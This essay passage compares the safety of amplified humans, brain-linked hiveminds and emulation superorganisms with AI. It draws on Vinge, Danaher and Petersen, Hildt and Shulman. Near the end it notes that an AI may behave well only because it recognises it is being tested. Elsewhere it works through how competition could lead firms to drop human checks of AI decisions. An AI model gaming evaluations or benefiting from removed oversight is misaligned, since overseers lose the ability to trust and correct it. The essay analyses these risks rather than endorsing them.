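In the 2005 talk, Vinge passed on an objection from his friend Mike Gannis, who argued that humans carry "millions of years of bloody baggage" in their brains, and that the aggression that helped their ancestors could be suicidal in beings with far greater powers. A machine designed from scratch might be much less destructive. Gannis added that he would trust only himself to become a god first. Vinge accepted the rest of the argument, but not that claim.

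Gannis was comparing people with a machine whose designers choose its motives. Today's AI systems learned from human writing, so they didn't start with a clean slate either. This weakens the case for AI, but it doesn't make an amplified human any safer.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge warned that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Early enhancements will probably be scarce and expensive, and people who badly want power have more reason than most to seek them. As remedies, Vinge proposed in 2005 that governments encourage public research, since nobody can ban secret military research, and that as many people as possible share the benefits. He argued that humanity as a whole is already wiser than any individual.

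Sharing the benefits widely makes it more likely that someone dangerous receives them. Suppose one person in a hundred would badly misuse a great increase in intelligence. If 30 people chosen at random receive it, the chance that at least one is dangerous is 26 per cent (1 − 0.99³⁰). With 1,000 people it is almost certain, but about 990 other enhanced people could resist the dangerous ones. Vinge's remedy therefore works if defence is about as easy as attack, but fails if one very clever person can do irreparable harm, for example with an engineered disease, before anyone else can respond.

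Safety also depends on how fast the change happens. In the 2010 talk, Vinge said that many enthusiasts see amplification as a "safe and comforting path". He thought that extreme amplification would not be especially safe if it came abruptly, because humans are "naturally bloody-minded", but that it could come gradually. Surgery and trials would make the change gradual at first, but later software updates might make it abrupt.

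Even a gradual change might not leave humans in control, because competition could remove them from the system. Suppose an AI takes one minute to make a business decision and a person takes nine more to check it. A firm that checks every decision makes six an hour, while a rival that checks none makes 60. If each decision earns $100, the careful firm earns $600 an hour and the rival earns $6,000, minus the cost of its mistakes. If one unchecked decision in 20 goes wrong, the rival makes three mistakes an hour and still earns more than the careful firm unless each mistake costs over $1,800. If the AI improves until only one in 200 goes wrong, the threshold rises to $18,000.

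The human check therefore becomes harder to justify as AI improves. The firm also counts only the losses it pays for itself, so it may drop the check even when mistakes do great harm to other people. Implants would help only if they shortened the nine-minute check, most of which the person spends understanding the decision. Laws could require human checks, but competing countries would be tempted to drop them, just as firms are.

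*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) explores where such competition might lead. In its dystopian scenarios, unrestrained evolution keeps producing complex and intelligent organisations but gradually eliminates the kinds of being we care about. Amplified humans could take part in every step of this process, each time giving up something that slowed them down.

Enhancement might also change what people want. Deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease has already made some patients impulsive or manic. An implant that improved reasoning could have subtler effects, and the user might sincerely approve of them because they would be judging them by their new values. Friends and doctors who knew the person before the implant would be better placed to notice.

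Benson-Tilsen worries about this most for brain emulations. The deeper parts of the brain that shape values are more varied than the cortex and harder to model, so engineers would have to fill in many details by trial and error. Brain links leave those parts in place, so an enhanced person would probably keep more of their original character than an emulation would, at least until the artificial part did most of the thinking.

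### Whether a hivemind would be good for its members

Linking people together also raises the question of whether they should want to remain individuals. Danaher and Petersen, in *In Defence of the Hivemind Society*, argue that they might reasonably choose not to. In the broad sense, a "hivemind" is any group whose members together make up a further agent that matters morally, as couples and companies perhaps already do. In the narrow sense, the members have dissolved into the group, and nobody could recover them as separate beings. Groups can move toward the narrow sense by sharing beliefs and intentions, by sharing experiences, or both.

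Danaher and Petersen imagine a collective like the Borg of *Star Trek*, except that it politely offers each person on Earth the choice of joining. They begin with an argument for keeping an open mind:

1. Moral norms have changed dramatically over time and between cultures.
2. People should therefore be open to the possibility that their present norms are wrong.
3. Individualism is one of those norms.
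4. People should therefore be open to alternatives to it.

They don't claim that this proves a hivemind would be good, and instead appeal to intimacy, impartiality and meaning, which people already value. This has some merit, since someone who could feel a stranger's pain as directly as their own would find it much harder to ignore.

However, Danaher and Petersen's own examples of moral change don't support a move towards hiveminds. They mention slavery, colonialism, women's legal rights, torture and the treatment of homosexuality. In each case, many societies came to give individuals more protection from the groups that had controlled them. Past mistakes are a reason to be humble about individualism, but these mistakes mostly came from too little individualism.

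Being open to an alternative also usually means being able to try it and go back, as someone who joins a commune can leave. Nobody could try the narrow kind of hivemind in this sense, because no separate person would remain to regret joining or ask to leave. Looser links that people can switch off would allow a real test, so they should come first.

Hildt (2019), in *Multi-Person Brain-To-Brain Interfaces*, explains what consent would require even in a loose network. Senders would need to know and control which signals the system records and passes on. This was easy in the BrainNet experiment, where each sender could transmit only "yes" or "no". It would be much harder with a technology that revealed more of a person's thoughts, and Hildt suggests that protecting autonomy may mean limiting which technologies a network uses. Receivers would need to choose what they receive, from whom and when,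 perhaps by blocking senders as people do on social media.

Hildt also thinks that large networks could make independent decisions almost impossible, because people would depend on signals whose origin was often unclear. A link that could give someone a new desire or intention would be worse than one that gave them false information, because a person can check a claim but has no reason to question a desire that feels like their own.

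Consent also depends on what happens to those who refuse. If linked teams did much better research than everyone else, a scientist might have to choose between joining one and losing their career. The polite collective in Danaher and Petersen's story could offer everyone a choice and still leave anyone who refused much worse off.

Dissent matters for safety as well as for freedom. A group that shares its memories also tends to share its mistakes, so it needs people who think separately. Separate people can act on their doubts by resigning, calling a journalist or refusing an order, and such refusals have sometimes prevented disasters. Danaher and Petersen could reply that a hivemind could have doubts too, since a single person often has conflicting desires. But a hivemind would have no separate members to act on those doubts in these ways.

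### Superorganisms that sacrifice their members

The most worrying kind of group mind would treat its members as expendable. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganism*, argues that competition among emulations would favour superorganisms, which are groups of related emulations ready to sacrifice themselves for the whole. The process might work like this:

1. An organisation finds an emulation that is skilled, loyal and willing to let the organisation delete it.
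2. It makes thousands of copies.
3. It modifies some of them, keeps those that work best and deletes the rest.
4. It outcompetes organisations whose members want rest, pay or survival.
5. It uses its profits to buy more computers and make more copies.

Shulman thinks superorganisms would pose a greater risk of overriding human values because their members cooperate so well. He also thinks they might help solve global coordination problems. A group whose members never betray each other could keep promises that ordinary governments would break.

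Altair and Sotala point out in an encyclopedia entry on superorganisms that most of the advantages come from how easily software can be copied. Living brains can't be copied so easily. If an organisation could double its emulations every hour, it could turn one into more than a million in 20 hours. Raising and educating one human adult takes about 20 years, and that adult may not turn out to be loyal. An emulation might also lose less by being deleted for its group than a person does by dying for one. If it was copied this morning, it might lose only a few hours of memories, while nearly identical copies live on.

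If shared memory made everything a member knew available to the others, the group would lose much less when that member died. It would therefore have less reason to protect them, even though they might still be a separate person with as much to lose as anyone.

Exocortices could be copied too, even though brains can't. A linked group could try a thousand versions of the software in its members' devices and keep whichever made the group most effective. If that version also made members more obedient, the group would be selecting for obedience even if nobody intended it. Over time, these software changes could make a group of living people more like Shulman's superorganism.

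Internal discipline carries over most easily to linked human minds, since people already die for armies and nations without being copies of one another. Links that exposed private thoughts would let leaders find disloyal members before they acted. The same links could help rival countries check that neither was secretly breaking a treaty, a version of the benefit Shulman had in mind. A society would have to decide who could read whose thoughts before it knew which of these uses would prevail.

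Vinge wrote in 2010 that perhaps the most important issue for long-term optimism is what the unit of natural selection will be in the new era. If groups compete and their members are replaceable, competition will protect the members' welfare only as far as that welfare helps the group. Linked humans would be better protected than emulations, because a group that can't copy its members has to keep them alive and reasonably willing to take part.

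### Safer, or only more familiar

Amplified humans may seem safer than AI partly because people have thousands of years of experience with what ambitious humans do and how to restrain them. That experience is a much better guide to slightly enhanced people than to greatly enhanced ones, because many of the restraints depend on ordinary human limits. A dictator has to sleep, can't read every report, needs thousands of officials and soldiers who might refuse to obey, and eventually dies. A person with an exocortex could escape some of these limits, and a group mind that replaced its members could escape all of them.

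AI is less familiar than the human mind but in some ways easier to test. Engineers can give a thousand copies of a program the same opportunity to misbehave, then change one detail and repeat the test. They can also stop the program, save it and compare it with an earlier version. Nobody could ethically do this to a person, and if a new implant makes someone cruel, their earlier brain can't be restored. But an AI may behave well because it recognises the test, and its mistakes can spread to millions of copies at once.

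A route is safer, and not just more familiar, if problems develop slowly, independent people can notice them, and someone can still reverse the change. Small enhancements do well by these standards, especially if many people have them and can switch them off. Secretly enhancing a few people does badly, as does merging with an AI that nobody fully understands.

Much of the safety of human enhancement comes from how slow it is. Long trials give doctors time to discover changes in personality, and society time to decide who should have the devices. A crash programme to produce superintelligent humans before AI arrived would have to shorten those trials and begin with a small group, so speeding it up would make it less safe.
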